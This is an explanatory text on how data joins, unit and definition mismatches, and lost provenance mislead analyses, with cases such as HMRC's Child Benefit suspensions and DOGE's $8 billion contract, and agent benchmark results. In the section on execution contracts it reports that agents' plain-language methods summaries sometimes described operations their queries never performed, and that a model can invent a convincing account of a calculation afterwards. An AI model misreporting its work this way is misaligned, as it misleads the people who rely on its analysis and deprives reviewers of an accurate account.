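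Real birth dates cluster, which produces more chance matches than an even spread would. Goel, Meredith and colleagues (2020) accounted for this in *One Person, One Vote* when they estimated how many Americans voted twice in the 2012 presidential election. They grouped vote records by first name, last name and year of birth, and counted the pairs in each group that shared a birthday. They then subtracted roughly the number expected by chance, n(n−1)/2 × Σp², where n is the number of records in the group and p is the probability of each birthday. They estimated p separately for each first name because, for example, many women called June were born in June.

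In a cleaned sample of 104 million vote records, 763,133 pairs shared a name and date of birth. After subtracting the matches expected by chance, about 21,700 apparent double votes remained, so 97% of the pairs were two different people. This is equivalent to about one voter in 4,000 when scaled up to the whole electorate. An earlier method, which ignored how names go in and out of fashion, would have found about 200,000 double votes in the same sample.

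Even the lower estimate may be too high, because clerks sometimes mark the wrong person as having voted. One North Carolina legislator appeared to have voted in two states because his mother had signed next to his old registration in South Carolina. Goel and colleagues calculate that a clerical error rate of 1.3% would explain nearly all the apparent double votes. When they checked poll books in Philadelphia, they found that electronic records wrongly showed a vote for 1% of the registrations that had not been used to vote.

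Some states were already acting on matches like these. States in the Interstate Crosscheck Program shared their voter rolls and looked for registrations in different states with the same first name, last name and date of birth. In 2013 the program announced 1,395,074 "potential duplicate voters" in 15 states.

Goel and colleagues obtained the list that Crosscheck had sent to Iowa before the 2012 election. It also showed whether the last four digits of the two social security numbers agreed. Two different people have only a 1 in 10,000 chance of sharing those digits, so agreement almost certainly means one person. Both numbers were available for 34,900 of the 100,140 pairs:

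| 2012 pairs | Digits agree (one person) | Digits differ (two people) |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 25,987 | 8,913 |
| Both registrations used to vote | 7 | 1,476 |
| Only the earlier-dated registration used | 2,542 | 1,678 |

About 74% of all the pairs were one person registered twice, so the list was fairly reliable for finding duplicate registrations. But among pairs in which both registrations had been used to vote, only 0.5% were one person, because people with two registrations almost always vote only once, while two different people often both vote. An analyst who tested the matching rule on a random sample of the list would have found it mostly right, and could then have used it to accuse well over a thousand innocent people of voting twice.

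Indiana told its registrars to cancel a registration if another state had one with the same name and date of birth and a later registration date. But the registration with the earlier date isn't always the abandoned one. Some people move away and come back, and some states record the date of the last change rather than the original date. In the Iowa data, 2,542 people voted once, using the registration with the earlier date, and seven voted twice. The Indiana rule would have put more than 300 legitimate votes at risk for each double vote it prevented.

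These figures cover one state's list and only the pairs with known numbers. Goel and colleagues note that double voting might be five to ten times more common nationally, but the rule would still block many more legitimate votes than double votes.

### When the missing match is the evidence

Missed matches do less damage if they are spread evenly across the groups being compared. Suppose 100 people out of 1,000 in each of two groups went to hospital. If the linkage finds 85 of them in each group, both rates come out at 8.5% instead of 10%, but the comparison between the groups is still right. If it finds 95 in the first group and 75 in the second, the second group looks healthier, and a health board might move money away from it.

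The join will probably lose more records from some groups than from others. People who change their surname on marriage, move often or have names with several spellings in the Latin alphabet are harder to link. With the weights above, two records of someone who has changed surname and moved score only about 8, even if the dates of birth agree.

Whereas the analysis in the hospital example misses events that happened, one that looks for people with no match can report events that didn't, because it treats every record missing from the second table as a finding. The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) describes an analysis of this kind that the UK tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), ran in 2025 on Child Benefit, which goes to parents who live in the UK.

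The Home Office compared claimants with airline passenger records and flagged those who seemed to have left the country and stayed away. By October, HMRC had opened enquiries into 23,794 of them, suspending their payments immediately. By April 2026, it had confirmed that 59% were eligible and that 38% had made fraudulent or incorrect claims. The remaining enquiries were still open.

The travel data could not show that someone was still abroad. Airlines submit passenger details before departure, so a cancelled trip could count as a departure. The data covered only flights, so a family that flew out and came home by ferry or through the Channel Tunnel appeared never to have returned. People who flew from Northern Ireland and came back through Ireland and across the land border also appeared to be still abroad.

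Some records were wrong or missing. The Detail's *HMRC 'urgently reviewing' flawed benefit crackdown as families impacted across the UK* reports that one family flew from Heathrow to Vienna for five days and then back to Heathrow. HMRC told them it had no record of their return.

The route through Ireland can explain only a small part of the roughly 14,000 suspensions of eligible people, because only about 800 of the claimants lived in Northern Ireland. It still received much of the early attention.

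In a 2024 pilot, experienced staff checked payroll tax records before opening an enquiry and removed the 12% of matches in which the claimant appeared to still work in the UK. For the full rollout, HMRC moved this check to the end of the process because it was using temporary staff and considered the check too complicated for them. In the autumn it brought back a simpler version, which alone restored 5,327 payments.

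Even in the pilot, HMRC cleared 46% of the matches it investigated, either by confirming eligibility or through the payroll check. HMRC attributes the higher figure in the rollout to its later decision to let people confirm eligibility by telephone, and the National Audit Office agrees that this probably lowered the standard of proof. So some of the 59% may not have been eligible. But HMRC also ended payments to people who didn't reply, so the 38% may include eligible parents who gave up or never saw the letter.

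The rollout also contained a silent error in the narrow sense. The pilot had looked for absences over the previous 12 months, but the rollout went back five years. HMRC had not planned this change and noticed it only after the rollout had begun, because the proportion of claimants who matched was about the same as before. The longer period made the analysis more likely to flag parents for absences that ended before their child was born. Comparing the end date of each absence with the child's date of birth would have exposed those cases.

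HMRC told the auditors that staff, not software, decided to suspend each payment, so this was not a failure of AI. But an agent asked to find claimants who had left the country could easily run the same comparison and produce a plausible list of names. HMRC learned of the problem mainly from the people on HMRC's own list, who made many of the 22,500 calls it handled by February 2026. The data still had some value, since HMRC estimates that the rollout saved £60 million.

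### How well agents join mismatched data

*Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?* (Ma, Shankar and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on joins like these. Its Data Agent Benchmark has 54 questions about 12 datasets, each split across at least two database systems. In 26 of the questions, the keys are mismatched on purpose. A book might be "bid_123" in one table and "bref_123" in the other. In another dataset, a quarter of the ID fields have stray spaces at the end. In a third dataset, the agent has to know that the index symbol N225 belongs to the Tokyo Stock Exchange.

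Five models tried each question 50 times. The best, Gemini 3 Pro, was right on 38% of first attempts in March 2026, averaged across the datasets. Given 50 attempts, it found the right answer at least once for 69% of the questions, but a user who doesn't know the answer can't tell which attempt is right. In a separate test with five attempts per question, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 44%, and 51% inside a commercial agent that first catalogues the tables and how they relate. The leading models of late 2026 are considerably stronger than any of these, so these scores don't show how well current models perform.

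The results for individual datasets are more useful because they separate easy joins from hard ones. Claude Opus 4.6 answered every question about the books correctly on every attempt, so it could handle a changed prefix. The music dataset required record linkage, which meant working out which differently written entries referred to the same recording. The model succeeded in one attempt out of 15 on that dataset, and in two out of 15 when run inside the commercial agent. The gap between the datasets is large, although each had only three questions and they also differed in other ways.

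The main test was easier than real work in two ways. The agents received hints about the data, including a note that the two book identifiers referred to the same books despite their different formats. A council's files would rarely come with such a note. The scoring also accepted any answer that contained the correct values, even if it also contained wrong ones.

Ma and colleagues had GPT-5 sort 1,147 wrong answers from runs that finished normally by cause. In 45% the agent had a sound plan but carried it out incorrectly, in 40% the plan itself was wrong, and in 15% the agent used the wrong data. In one case, the agent misclassified patients because its search for "MALE" also matched "FEMALE".

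In *EcoTable*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) present a system that finds the tables a question needs and writes code to make them fit together. They reviewed 100 failures by hand and compared the causes across three models. Errors in judging whether two columns could be joined came from misinterpreting what the data meant in 45 to 68% of cases, depending on the model, and from a lack of specialist knowledge in the rest.

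A model that misunderstands the data can create false matches. In one example, a model treats a factory's internal part numbers and a supplier's catalogue numbers as the same because the columns have similar names and both contain values such as "PN-8832", although the numbers come from unrelated systems. In another, a model rewrites "Google Cloud LLC" as "Alphabet Inc", its parent company, and combines the financial records of two separate legal entities. The ownership link is correct, but the records need to be matched by the legal entity that filed them.

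A model can miss matches if it lacks information about how the data is coded. New York City identifies each property by a ten-digit code, while some tables hold the borough, block and lot in separate columns. A model can't match the two formats if it lacks the information that a leading 1 means Manhattan.

Only 8 to 13% of the models' failures in writing code to reformat the data were syntax errors, which stop the program. The others were mistakes of meaning or knowledge, which can end up in the finished table.

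Wang and colleagues also tested the system with 800 questions on 1,214 tables built from New York's open data. They scored each set of joins on a scale that penalises both wrong and missing joins. *EcoTable* scored 65%, and a language model that did all the work itself scored 52%. The researchers had split the tables and added typing errors, so the scores don't measure how often joins fail on the city's files as published.

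Refusing a doubtful join may help more than writing better queries. Ahmed gave 21 questions about invented data to two versions of an agent. The direct version turned every question into a query and ran it, giving eight confidently wrong answers. The other version first checked permissions, names and joins, could decline to answer, and gave no confidently wrong answers. On the questions both answered, each was right 90% of the time, so the benefit came from declining. The test was tiny, and both versions received questions already interpreted for them.

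Someone who knows the data has to write the list of valid joins that a check like this needs. The list could have blocked the join between the two kinds of part number. It would not have helped the family who had returned from Vienna, because comparing departures with returns was reasonable, but the record of their flight home was missing.

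## Mismatched units and definitions

Two tables can join with every row matched once and still give a wrong answer because their numbers aren't comparable. In a unit mismatch, the numbers measure the same thing in different units, such as milligrams and micrograms. In a scale mismatch, one column might be in thousands and the other in millions, or one might hold fractions and the other percentages. Prices adjusted for inflation also differ in scale from unadjusted prices. In a definition mismatch, the numbers have the same name and often the same unit, but count different things. One city may count "staff" as the number of people it employs, while another adds up its employees' hours and reports the equivalent number of full-time jobs.

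Multiplying by the right factor usually fixes a unit or scale mismatch once someone notices it, but a definition mismatch may have no such fix. For example, converting a number of employees into full-time equivalents requires knowing their hours.

### A water reading that appears to pass

Suppose a city asks an agent whether its tap water meets a limit of 10 micrograms per litre (µg/L) for a metal. The laboratory reports in milligrams per litre (mg/L), and one reading is 0.012. A milligram is 1,000 micrograms, so the reading equals 12 µg/L, 20% over the limit. But if the agent's code compares 0.012 with 10 without converting the units, the sample appears to pass easily.

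The same code would pass any reading up to 10 mg/L, which is 1,000 times the limit. The memo would then state that every sample complied, which is what most officials expect. If the units were reversed, the code would compare a reading of 12 with a limit of 0.01, and nearly every sample in the city would fail. Someone would quickly investigate, so whether a unit mismatch goes unnoticed depends partly on its direction.

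Some calculations hide the mismatch because the unit cancels out. If the agent calculates the share of the metal that came from one treatment plant, it gets the right percentage whether it reads the figures as milligrams or micrograms. A correct percentage in the memo is therefore no evidence that the agent read the units correctly.

### A rail loan in the wrong year's prices

In August 2012 the UK's Department for Transport announced that it would award the West Coast rail franchise to a company called First, ahead of Virgin. In October it cancelled the competition because of technical flaws, which the department's *Report of the Laidlaw Inquiry* (2012) describes.

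A company that runs a rail franchise usually has little money of its own, so the department could require its parent group to promise it a loan in case of trouble. Officials had a model for sizing the loan, which ran each bid through 500 economic scenarios. They planned to raise the loan until the company defaulted in no more than 4.4% of those scenarios.

Nominal prices are the sums people actually pay, while real prices remove inflation by using the prices of one chosen year. At 3% inflation, for example, £100 million in 2010 prices is about £156 million in 2025 money. The department's model converted nominal figures to 2010 prices and gave the size of the loan in 2010 prices. Officials read that result as nominal, which made the loans nearly 50% too small. The same error affected a table the department had given bidders to help them estimate their loans.

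The result was in pounds either way, so nothing about it looked odd. The Laidlaw inquiry heard that officials had reviewed the model internally, but found no record of a model audit. The two terms are also easy to confuse. The inquiry's list of findings swaps them, although its detailed analysis has them right.

A second inconsistency may have mattered more. The model assumed that a 1% fall in the country's economic output would cut rail revenue by about 1.4%, but the department had told bidders that it would use 1.8% when adjusting their revenue forecasts. The accountants Ernst & Young, who tested the model for the inquiry, found that with the higher figure, some loans would have needed to be two to three times as large. At the loan sizes the department actually requested, the default rate could have been about 30%.

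The price error did not decide the outcome by itself, because the committee that set the loans departed from the published method and used its own judgment. It asked First for £190 million and Virgin for £40 million. The inquiry took no view on whether another bidder would have won without the flaws. The affair led to new government guidance on checking models.

### A saving of $8 billion that was $8 million

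In February 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the US cost-cutting initiative championed by Elon Musk, published a list of cancelled contracts with claimed savings of about $16 billion. Almost half came from one contract for support services at Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *DOGE claimed it saved $8 billion in one contract* (2025). DOGE listed the contract at $8 billion, but its maximum value was $8 million.

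The error came from the federal procurement database, which The Independent reported had shown $8 billion since September 2022. The contractor blamed a clerical error in the database record, according to a CNN report carried by KION.

MPR News' *DOGE released data about federal contract savings. It doesn’t add up* (2025), an analysis by the US broadcaster NPR, reports that the database entry changed to $8 million on 22 January 2025, a week before the contract ended. DOGE's published list still showed $8 billion for much of its first week, beside a link to a notice with the smaller figure. DOGE said it had always used $8 million in its calculations. When it corrected the list, the itemised savings fell to $8.5 billion, but its overall claim of $55 billion stayed the same.

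An agent that looked up this contract at any time in 2023 or 2024 would have copied the figure accurately, cited the official database and still been wrong by a factor of 1,000. Comparing the figure with ICE's budget would have exposed the error. Fortune (2025) pointed out that the agency's entire annual budget was around $9 billion, so a support contract for one of its offices could hardly be worth $8 billion.

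Even the corrected entry contained a definition mismatch. The $8 million was a ceiling on what ICE could order from the company, under a type of agreement that MPR News compares to a line of credit. ICE had already ordered $3.5 million of work, so cancelling the agreement could save at most $4.5 million. Many other entries also used ceilings, so this problem was more widespread than the extra zeros, though less dramatic. NPR estimated savings of about $2 billion from the contracts on the first list that it could confirm were cancelled.

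### News reports counted as kidnappings

In May 2014, after the mass abduction of schoolgirls in Chibok, the data journalism site FiveThirtyEight published articles on kidnapping in Nigeria that used GDELT, a database that software compiles from news stories around the world. A passage quoted in The Dish's *An Effort To Eradicate Education, Ctd* (2014) gives a total of 25,247 kidnappings, with the annual number rising from two in 1983 to 3,608 in 2013.

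GDELT's entries come from news reports, and the number of stories in the database had grown enormously. OpenNews quotes the social scientist Erin Simpson explaining that a GDELT count of 649 kidnappings meant 649 news stories about kidnappings. If a country had ten kidnappings every year, and the database included two stories about each in 1983 and 40 about each in 2013, the count would rise from 20 to 400 even though the number of kidnappings stayed the same.

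FiveThirtyEight had considered this explanation and argued that the increase was so large that it was "probably not solely the result of better reporting" or of more news being available online. But the size of the increase isn't enough to show this without a separate measure of how much news coverage grew.

The site later added a correction, which Salon (2014) quotes. GDELT tries to remove duplicate reports of an event but often fails when the reports conflict, as many did about Chibok. The correction also disclosed that GDELT entered the centre of Nigeria in the location column when a story gave no location, so an animated map showed too many kidnappings there.

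Simpson had worked on the software that turns news stories into GDELT entries, according to StatsChat's *One of the things social media is good for* (2014). She criticised the articles on Twitter. A council memo is unlikely to be read by anyone who helped build the database it uses.

Definition mismatches can also arise within a single table. *Data Analysis in the Wild* (2026), a benchmark that uses real-world data, found that when a table lists "male", "female" and "total" separately, models often add all three and count everyone twice. The paper attributes such errors to models not filtering the rows before calculating.

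### How agents handle units in tests

Few tests of agents isolate unit errors. Besides the unanswerable tasks described earlier, Shi and colleagues created 1,135 tasks in which they changed the form of a table but not the correct answer. In some, they converted a whole column, for example from kilograms to grams, and updated its label, so an agent that read the new label could still answer correctly.

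Only 15 of the tasks used such a conversion, too few for a useful comparison between models. The researchers also left out columns with no stated unit, so the tasks test whether an agent reads a unit label but not whether it notices a missing one.

A different edit was the most harmful for all eight models. It added table rows clearly marked as something other than real observations, such as totals, samples or simulated records. The models often included these rows in the calculation anyway, which is the same kind of mistake as adding "total" to "male" and "female".

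*Are LLMs Ready for Scientific Discovery?* (Shi, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on scientific data analysis and concluded that they "easily identify formulas and variables, yet overlook constraints like unit consistency". Physics had the highest rate of variable errors, at 14.5%. In these errors, a model typically recalled the right equation but applied it to the wrong variables, units or physical roles. The figure doesn't separate out unit errors. It also includes small, older models, which made far more variable errors than the stronger ones, so it is weak evidence about the best current agents.

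The clearest account of unit errors in a working system comes from physics. Dark matter researchers publish limits on how strongly a hypothetical particle could interact with ordinary matter. Some papers plot this strength and others plot its square or its inverse, so a public collection of the results has to convert them all to a standard form. *Towards LLM-Powered Automation of a Dark Matter Constraint Repository* (Yuan and Ramanathan, 2026) describes a pipeline for doing this. A language model read each curve from a figure, and a separate program contained the conversion formulas.

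One paper plotted the square of the strength, so the pipeline needed to take one square root. Sometimes the model took it before passing the values to the program, which then took it again. At other times neither took it, because each step left the conversion to the other. Either mistake turned correct readings into results wrong by a factor of about 100 million. A council's analysis could fail in the same way if two steps each multiplied a budget by 1,000 to convert thousands of pounds to pounds.

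Yuan and Ramanathan solved this by telling the model to report values exactly as plotted and to name the quantity, so that only the program converted them. The result for that paper then came within about 10% of the reference curve. Since the model might still convert values without being asked, the program also checks whether their size fits the named quantity. This check once prevented a millionfold error. When the program has no approved formula for a quantity, it sends the paper to a person.

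A fixed list of formulas can't cover every paper. Yuan and Ramanathan also tested an agent that did its own conversions and could check the results against numbers in the text. With Claude Fable 5 running both systems, the agent met their standard of accuracy and completeness for 52.6% of curves, compared with 20.9% for the pipeline. In one case, the pipeline output the correct equation but didn't apply it, while the agent did. The two systems differed in many other ways, so the result doesn't show that an agent converts units more reliably than a program with the right formula.

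### Checking units step by step

Dimensional analysis checks a calculation by its units. A dimension is a kind of quantity, such as mass, length or time, and a unit is a fixed amount of that quantity. Milligrams and micrograms, for example, are both units of mass. When a calculation multiplies or divides numbers, it does the same to their units. It can add, subtract or compare numbers only if they have the same dimension.

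Suppose a treatment plant releases 2 million litres of water a day, containing 12 µg/L of the metal. To find how much metal it releases, the agent should multiply:

2,000,000 L/day × 12 µg/L = 24,000,000 µg/day

The litres cancel, which leaves micrograms per day, the right kind of unit for a daily amount of metal. The result converts to 24 grams per day. If the agent divided instead, the unit would be L²/(µg × day), which has no sensible meaning here, so the formula must be wrong.

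Checking dimensions alone would not catch the error in the water reading, because mg/L and µg/L are both mass per volume. The software also has to know the size of each unit. Typed units provide this by storing every number together with its unit. Pint, a library for the programming language Python, works this way. With the water reading, the steps are:

1. The agent's code loads the reading as 0.012 mg/L and the limit as 10 µg/L.
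2. The software confirms that both are mass per volume. If one were in mg/day, it would stop with an error.
3. It converts the reading: 0.012 mg/L × 1,000 µg/mg = 12 µg/L.
4. It compares 12 with 10 and reports that the sample exceeds the limit.

Typed units also help prevent double conversion. Once the software has changed 0.012 mg/L to 12 µg/L, a later request for µg/L does not change the number. But the code has to attach the right unit at the start. If the agent wrongly labels the laboratory's column as µg/L, the software will compare 0.012 µg/L with 10 µg/L and pass the sample.

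The method can also miss errors in quantities that have no unit. The particle strength in the physics example is a pure number, and so is its square root, so the units are the same whether the pipeline takes the root once, twice or never. Yuan and Ramanathan could use units to catch some other errors, such as a quantity in GeV⁻² where the formula needs GeV⁻¹ (GeV is a unit of energy), but they needed the check on the size of the values to catch the square-root error.

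### Same unit, different meaning

Ordinary typed units would have caught few of the mistakes in this section:

| Mistake | Units of the two figures | Would a unit check catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Water reading compared with the limit | mg/L and µg/L | Yes |
| Loan in 2010 prices read as nominal | Pounds and pounds | Only if the unit includes the price year |
| $8 million entered as $8 billion | Dollars and dollars | No |
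| Spending ceiling listed as a saving | Dollars and dollars | Only if ceilings and savings have separate types |
| News reports counted as kidnappings | A count and a count | Only if reports and events have separate types |

A programmer can create narrower types, such as "pounds in 2010 prices", and make the software reject any sum that mixes them with nominal pounds. This would have stopped the rail error if someone had labelled the model's output correctly. It wouldn't have helped with the contract, because the $8 billion figure was correctly labelled as dollars but the amount was wrong.

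Narrower types are most useful when two columns share a heading. Suppose region A reports 60 nurses and region B reports 50, and an agent concludes that A has more. A's figure is a headcount, and half of its nurses work half-time. B's figure is in full-time equivalents, which count two half-time nurses as one. A has only 45 full-time equivalents, fewer than B. A unit check would miss the error because both columns are in "nurses".

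Different definitions of a year can cause the same problem. The US government's 2024 fiscal year ran from October 2023 to September 2024. Suppose an emergency programme ran only from October 2023 to March 2024, and each month it spent $1 million and helped 100 new families. An agent that joins spending by fiscal year to families by calendar year will match 2024 with 2024, divide $6 million by 300 families, and report a cost of $20,000 per family. The true cost was $10,000. The join is complete and the units are correct, but the spending covers six months of the programme and the family count covers only three.

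If the software gave fiscal and calendar years separate types, it would reject that join. The agent still couldn't calculate the correct figure, because an annual total doesn't show how much was spent each month. It would need monthly data, and if the publisher had none, the agent should say that it can't calculate the cost per family from these tables.

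## Losing the record of where a figure came from

A label such as "2010 prices" or "fiscal year" prevents a mismatch only if it stays with the number. Publishers often put these labels in a footnote or a separate guide, so an agent can easily copy the number without them. The label is part of the figure's provenance, the record of where the figure came from and what people or software did to it.

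### What a full record contains

Take the memo that wrongly recommended Millfield because of its score of 21,000. With invented details, a full record for that number might look like this:

| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Publishers | Weather service; statistics office |
| Versions | Hot days in 2025, second release; population estimates for 2025, first release |
| Retrieved | 4 May 2026 |
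| Rows and columns | "Days above 32 °C", four districts; "People over 65 living alone", four districts |
| Transformations | Inner join on area code, leaving three rows; days × people in each row |
| Caveats | The population file uses new boundaries and some new area codes |
| Margin of error | ±300 people in each district |

With this record, a reader could find two problems that don't appear in the memo. First, four rows went into the join and three came out, so a district is missing, and the caveat about area codes suggests why. Second, Millfield's estimate of 1,500 residents has a margin of error of 300, so the true number could be anywhere from 1,200 to 1,800, and its score anywhere from 16,800 to 25,200. Eastbank's score of 20,400 is inside that range, so the data could not reliably rank Millfield above Eastbank even if Harbour did not exist.

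If someone repeats the analysis in June and gets a different score, the version and retrieval date can help them tell whether the agent made a mistake or the statistics office revised its file.

### The W3C model

In 2013 the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, published PROV, a standard format for such records. It covers the "entities, activities, and people" involved in producing something, so that readers can judge its quality (Groth and Moreau, 2013, *PROV-Overview*).

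In PROV, an entity is a thing, such as a table, a chart or a memo. An activity uses entities or produces new ones, as a join does. An agent bears some responsibility for an activity, and can be a person, an organisation or a piece of software. A data agent, the officer who typed the question and the council that employs the officer are therefore all agents.

In these terms, the record of Millfield's score would contain statements like these:

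- The join (an activity) used the weather table and the population table (entities).
- The join generated a combined table.
- The multiplication used the combined table and generated the score of 21,000.
- The data agent carried out both activities on behalf of the officer, who acted on behalf of the council.

*PROV Model Primer* (Gil and Miles, 2013) works through a similar example. A newspaper publishes a chart of crime by region, based on government data, and a blogger, Betty, thinks she has spotted an error. She follows the record back from the chart to the regional totals, and then to the original dataset and a list of regions. She also learns that Derek, who works for Chart Generators Inc, both grouped the data and drew the chart, so she can check each step herself or ask him.

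The W3C's PROV standard treats every revision of a file as a new entity, so a record should identify the release and not just the dataset. It also distinguishes what an activity used from what the result depends on. *PROV-DM* gives the example of a painter who mixes a paint that never reaches the canvas. Similarly, an agent may open ten files and calculate a figure from two of them, and a reader can't tell from a log of all ten which two it used in the calculation.

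The standard lets whoever writes the record choose how much detail to include, so a record that traced the memo only to "the statistics office's website" could follow the format and still be nearly useless. PROV can also document who made the record and when. This matters if the agent makes it, because a log that software wrote as each step ran is better evidence than an account the language model composed afterwards.

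### How an agent loses the record

An agent starts with much of this information, because it downloads each file from a known address at a known time. It can then lose the information at several points.

An agent may never read a dataset's caveats. If it previews only the first and last few rows of a file, it will miss a warning on a separate notes sheet.

An agent may read a caveat and then lose it. A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so the software around it often replaces earlier material with a summary during a long task. Suppose the statistics office warns that its estimates for small districts are too uncertain for rankings. The summary will probably keep "Millfield: 1,500" and drop the warning, because the agent's calculations use only the number.

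Some systems divide the work between agents, so that one finds the data, another analyses it and a third writes the memo. If the writing agent receives only "Millfield, 21,000", it can't mention the row that the join dropped. In *PROV-AGENT*, Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues (2025) warn that errors spread when one agent's output becomes another's input. They also argue that existing provenance methods don't capture agents' prompts, responses and decisions or connect them to the final results. Their system extends PROV to record these exchanges almost as they happen, partly through the Model Context Protocol. This record would help someone trace the error but wouldn't prevent it.

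Finally, the agent has to cite a source in the memo. It may put a link to the statistics office's home page beside the score of 21,000, even though the agent calculated that score and the office never published it.

### Citations and traces

A precise citation is enough to check a number that the agent copied, such as Millfield's 1,500 residents, because a reader can look it up in the table. To check a number that the agent calculated, the reader also needs a record of the calculation, such as an execution trace, which stores the queries, code and intermediate results so that someone can recompute the answer. For example, the correct ranking, with Harbour first, and the wrong one, with Millfield first, come from the same two tables and would have identical citations.

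Dutta and Moharir set out seven conditions that a trace should meet before anyone treats it as support for an answer. The examples here apply them to the council's request:

| Condition | What it requires | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | The trace records the measure, filters, period and join | The agent doesn't record what counts as a hot day |
| Executable | It contains a query or program that software can run or check | The agent stores only a written explanation |
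| Schema-valid | The tables and columns it uses exist | The query asks for "district" but the column is "ward" |
| Operator-faithful | The operations match the request | The query adds up temperatures instead of counting hot days |
| Replayable | Running it again on the same data gives the same result | The publisher has replaced the file and the agent kept no copy |
| Answer-consistent | The final text follows from the result | The query ranks Harbour first but the memo recommends Millfield |
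| Auditable | A reviewer can inspect the calculation and its assumptions | The agent stores only the final answer |

To make these conditions easier to check, Dutta and Moharir propose an execution contract, a short, structured statement of the calculation the agent intends to run. In their example, a user wants to know which region had the highest revenue per customer last quarter, excluding trial accounts. The contract lists the two tables, the customer number that joins them, the filters, the grouping by region, and the numerator and denominator. Software can then compare the contract with the query and block the answer if, for example, the query doesn't exclude trial accounts.

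By default, the agent should write the contract before it sees any values, because a model that has already seen a result can invent a convincing account of a calculation it never planned. But an agent that avoids looking at the data can't discover that Harbour's area code has changed. Dutta and Moharir allow exceptions for tasks such as finding outliers or duplicates, provided the agent records in the contract why it needed to look. They did not test whether hiding the values helps.

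### Right answers from invalid calculations

They did test contracts, using the 100 database questions and the small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, from the earlier experiment. The model answered every question in three ways: writing the query directly, first summarising the planned operations in ordinary language, and first writing a contract.

| Result, out of 100 questions | Query only | Summary first | Contract first |
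|---|---|---|---|
| Query ran | 84 | 83 | 82 |
| Trace passed the checks | 39 | 43 | 40 |
| Answer was right | 20 | 22 | 24 |
| Answer was right but trace failed | 11 | 13 | 11 |
| Share of right answers whose trace failed | 55% | 59% | 46% |

Roughly half of the right answers therefore came from calculations that failed the checks. A query that is right only by luck could give a wrong answer after the next data update.

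The percentages in the last row are very uncertain, because each depends on only 20 to 24 right answers. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 26% to 67% for the contract method and from about 32% to 77% for the direct method. These ranges overlap too much to show that contracts reduce the problem. Contracts also made little difference to the number of right answers or valid traces. They might help more with a stronger model.

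The checks probably overstate the problem too. A program compared the operations in each query with those in a known correct query, and it could fail a valid query that was written differently if it couldn't establish that the two were equivalent. This mistake is especially likely among queries that got the right answer, since equivalence to the correct query is one of the main reasons a query does so. The program also mainly tested whether each query ran, used real columns, performed the right operations and matched the final answer, rather than scoring all seven conditions separately.

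With the method that used ordinary-language summaries, 83 queries ran, but the final answer agreed with both the query and the summary in only 67 cases. The summaries sometimes described operations that the queries did not perform, so a council that receives a clear "methods" paragraph from an agent should ask for the query as well.

Keeping the query requires more care when the data are personal. The trace for a benefits analysis might contain names or case details, so an agency would have to restrict who can read it and decide how long to keep it.

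### How an estimate of £400 billion lost its source

People lose track of where figures came from in similar ways. The consultancy Public First estimated that generative AI could be worth "over £400 billion" to the UK economy by 2030 in *Google's Impact in the UK 2023* (2023), a report Google commissioned. Google's *Unlocking the AI-powered opportunity in the UK* (2023) presented the estimate as what could happen "under the right conditions".

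The estimate relied partly on a language model. Public First took 17,000 work tasks from a US database of occupations and used the model to classify how likely AI was to at least halve the time each one took. It then weighted the tasks by their importance to each job and converted the results to British occupations. It also assumed that the full effect on the economy would take 10 to 20 years, well beyond 2030. The methodology section covers all this in six bullet points and doesn't include the classifications or weights, so nobody could recompute the £400 billion from that section alone.

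In January 2025 the figure entered official policy through the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), written by the technology investor Matt Clifford. The plan states that AI adoption could add £400 billion to the economy by 2030, but omits the condition and the assumption about timing. A footnote gives Public First's name and the report's title, but not that Google commissioned the report.

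Skills England, a government body, used the figure in an October 2025 report on AI skills. The report's *Executive summary with introduction and next steps* (2025) still named the Public First report but changed "over £400 billion" to "up to £400 billion", which turned a minimum into a maximum. Skills England's press release, *Help for UK businesses to fill £400bn AI skills gap*, credited only the action plan. Its headline also attached the number to a skills gap, although Public First had estimated the value of AI to the whole economy. The release quoted a Google director welcoming the work but did not disclose that Google had commissioned the estimate.

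National Technology News' *New government measures address ‘major AI skills gap’* then described the £400 billion as a figure "the government previously estimated". In a little over two years, an estimate that a company had commissioned had come to be attributed to the government.

In October 2026, the shadow AI minister, Ben Spencer, asked what evidence supported the £400 billion figure. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that it came from the report Google commissioned (UK Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). He also gave a newer range of £55 billion to £140 billion, with a central estimate of £120 billion, and called these estimates "hugely uncertain". He did not withdraw the £400 billion figure in his answer, as Stan (2026) pointed out in *UK AI growth figure of £400bn came from a Google report*.

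Even this answer left out a source. It attributed the newer range to a government assessment that AI and data investment could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points to productivity growth. But according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a minister had already given the House of Lords the same range in November 2025 and credited it to the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation. The UK government's *Interim government response to the AI Champions AI adoption plans* also credits the OECD. Stan reports that the lower range comes from the government's own model, so officials may have converted the OECD's percentages into pounds. The parliamentary answer doesn't show which part came from the OECD and which from the government.

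The £400 billion figure is a forecast for 2030, so none of this proves it wrong. But readers would probably have treated it more cautiously if they had known that a company selling AI had commissioned it. W3C gives a similar case as a reason to record who is responsible for data, noting that people may trust an independent organisation more than a lobby group. An agent that finds the press release today could copy the number correctly, cite an official government page and still mislead a council about where the number came from.

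### A complete record of a wrong analysis

An answer can be wrong even when its trace is complete. Dutta and Moharir state that a valid trace doesn't guarantee that the data are complete, fair or suitable for a decision. For example, anyone who repeated the query for the mistyped $8 billion immigration contract on the same data would have got $8 billion again.

Their experiment also supports this caution. Across the three methods, 122 traces passed the checks, but only 31 led to right answers. The other 91 answers were marked wrong, which could reflect ambiguous questions or acceptable alternative readings as well as real mistakes. The checks may also have been too coarse. The paper's list of failures includes a missing filter but not a filter with the wrong value, so a query for the wrong year might have passed.

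The Millfield calculation could pass as well. The query runs, the columns exist, a second run gives 21,000 again and the memo matches the result. The calculation arguably isn't faithful to the request, because the council wanted all its districts compared. But software that compares the query with the contract would find the planned join on the planned key. The sample contract in the paper has no line for the expected number of rows. If the council's contract had specified four rows, the software could have stopped the memo when the join returned three.

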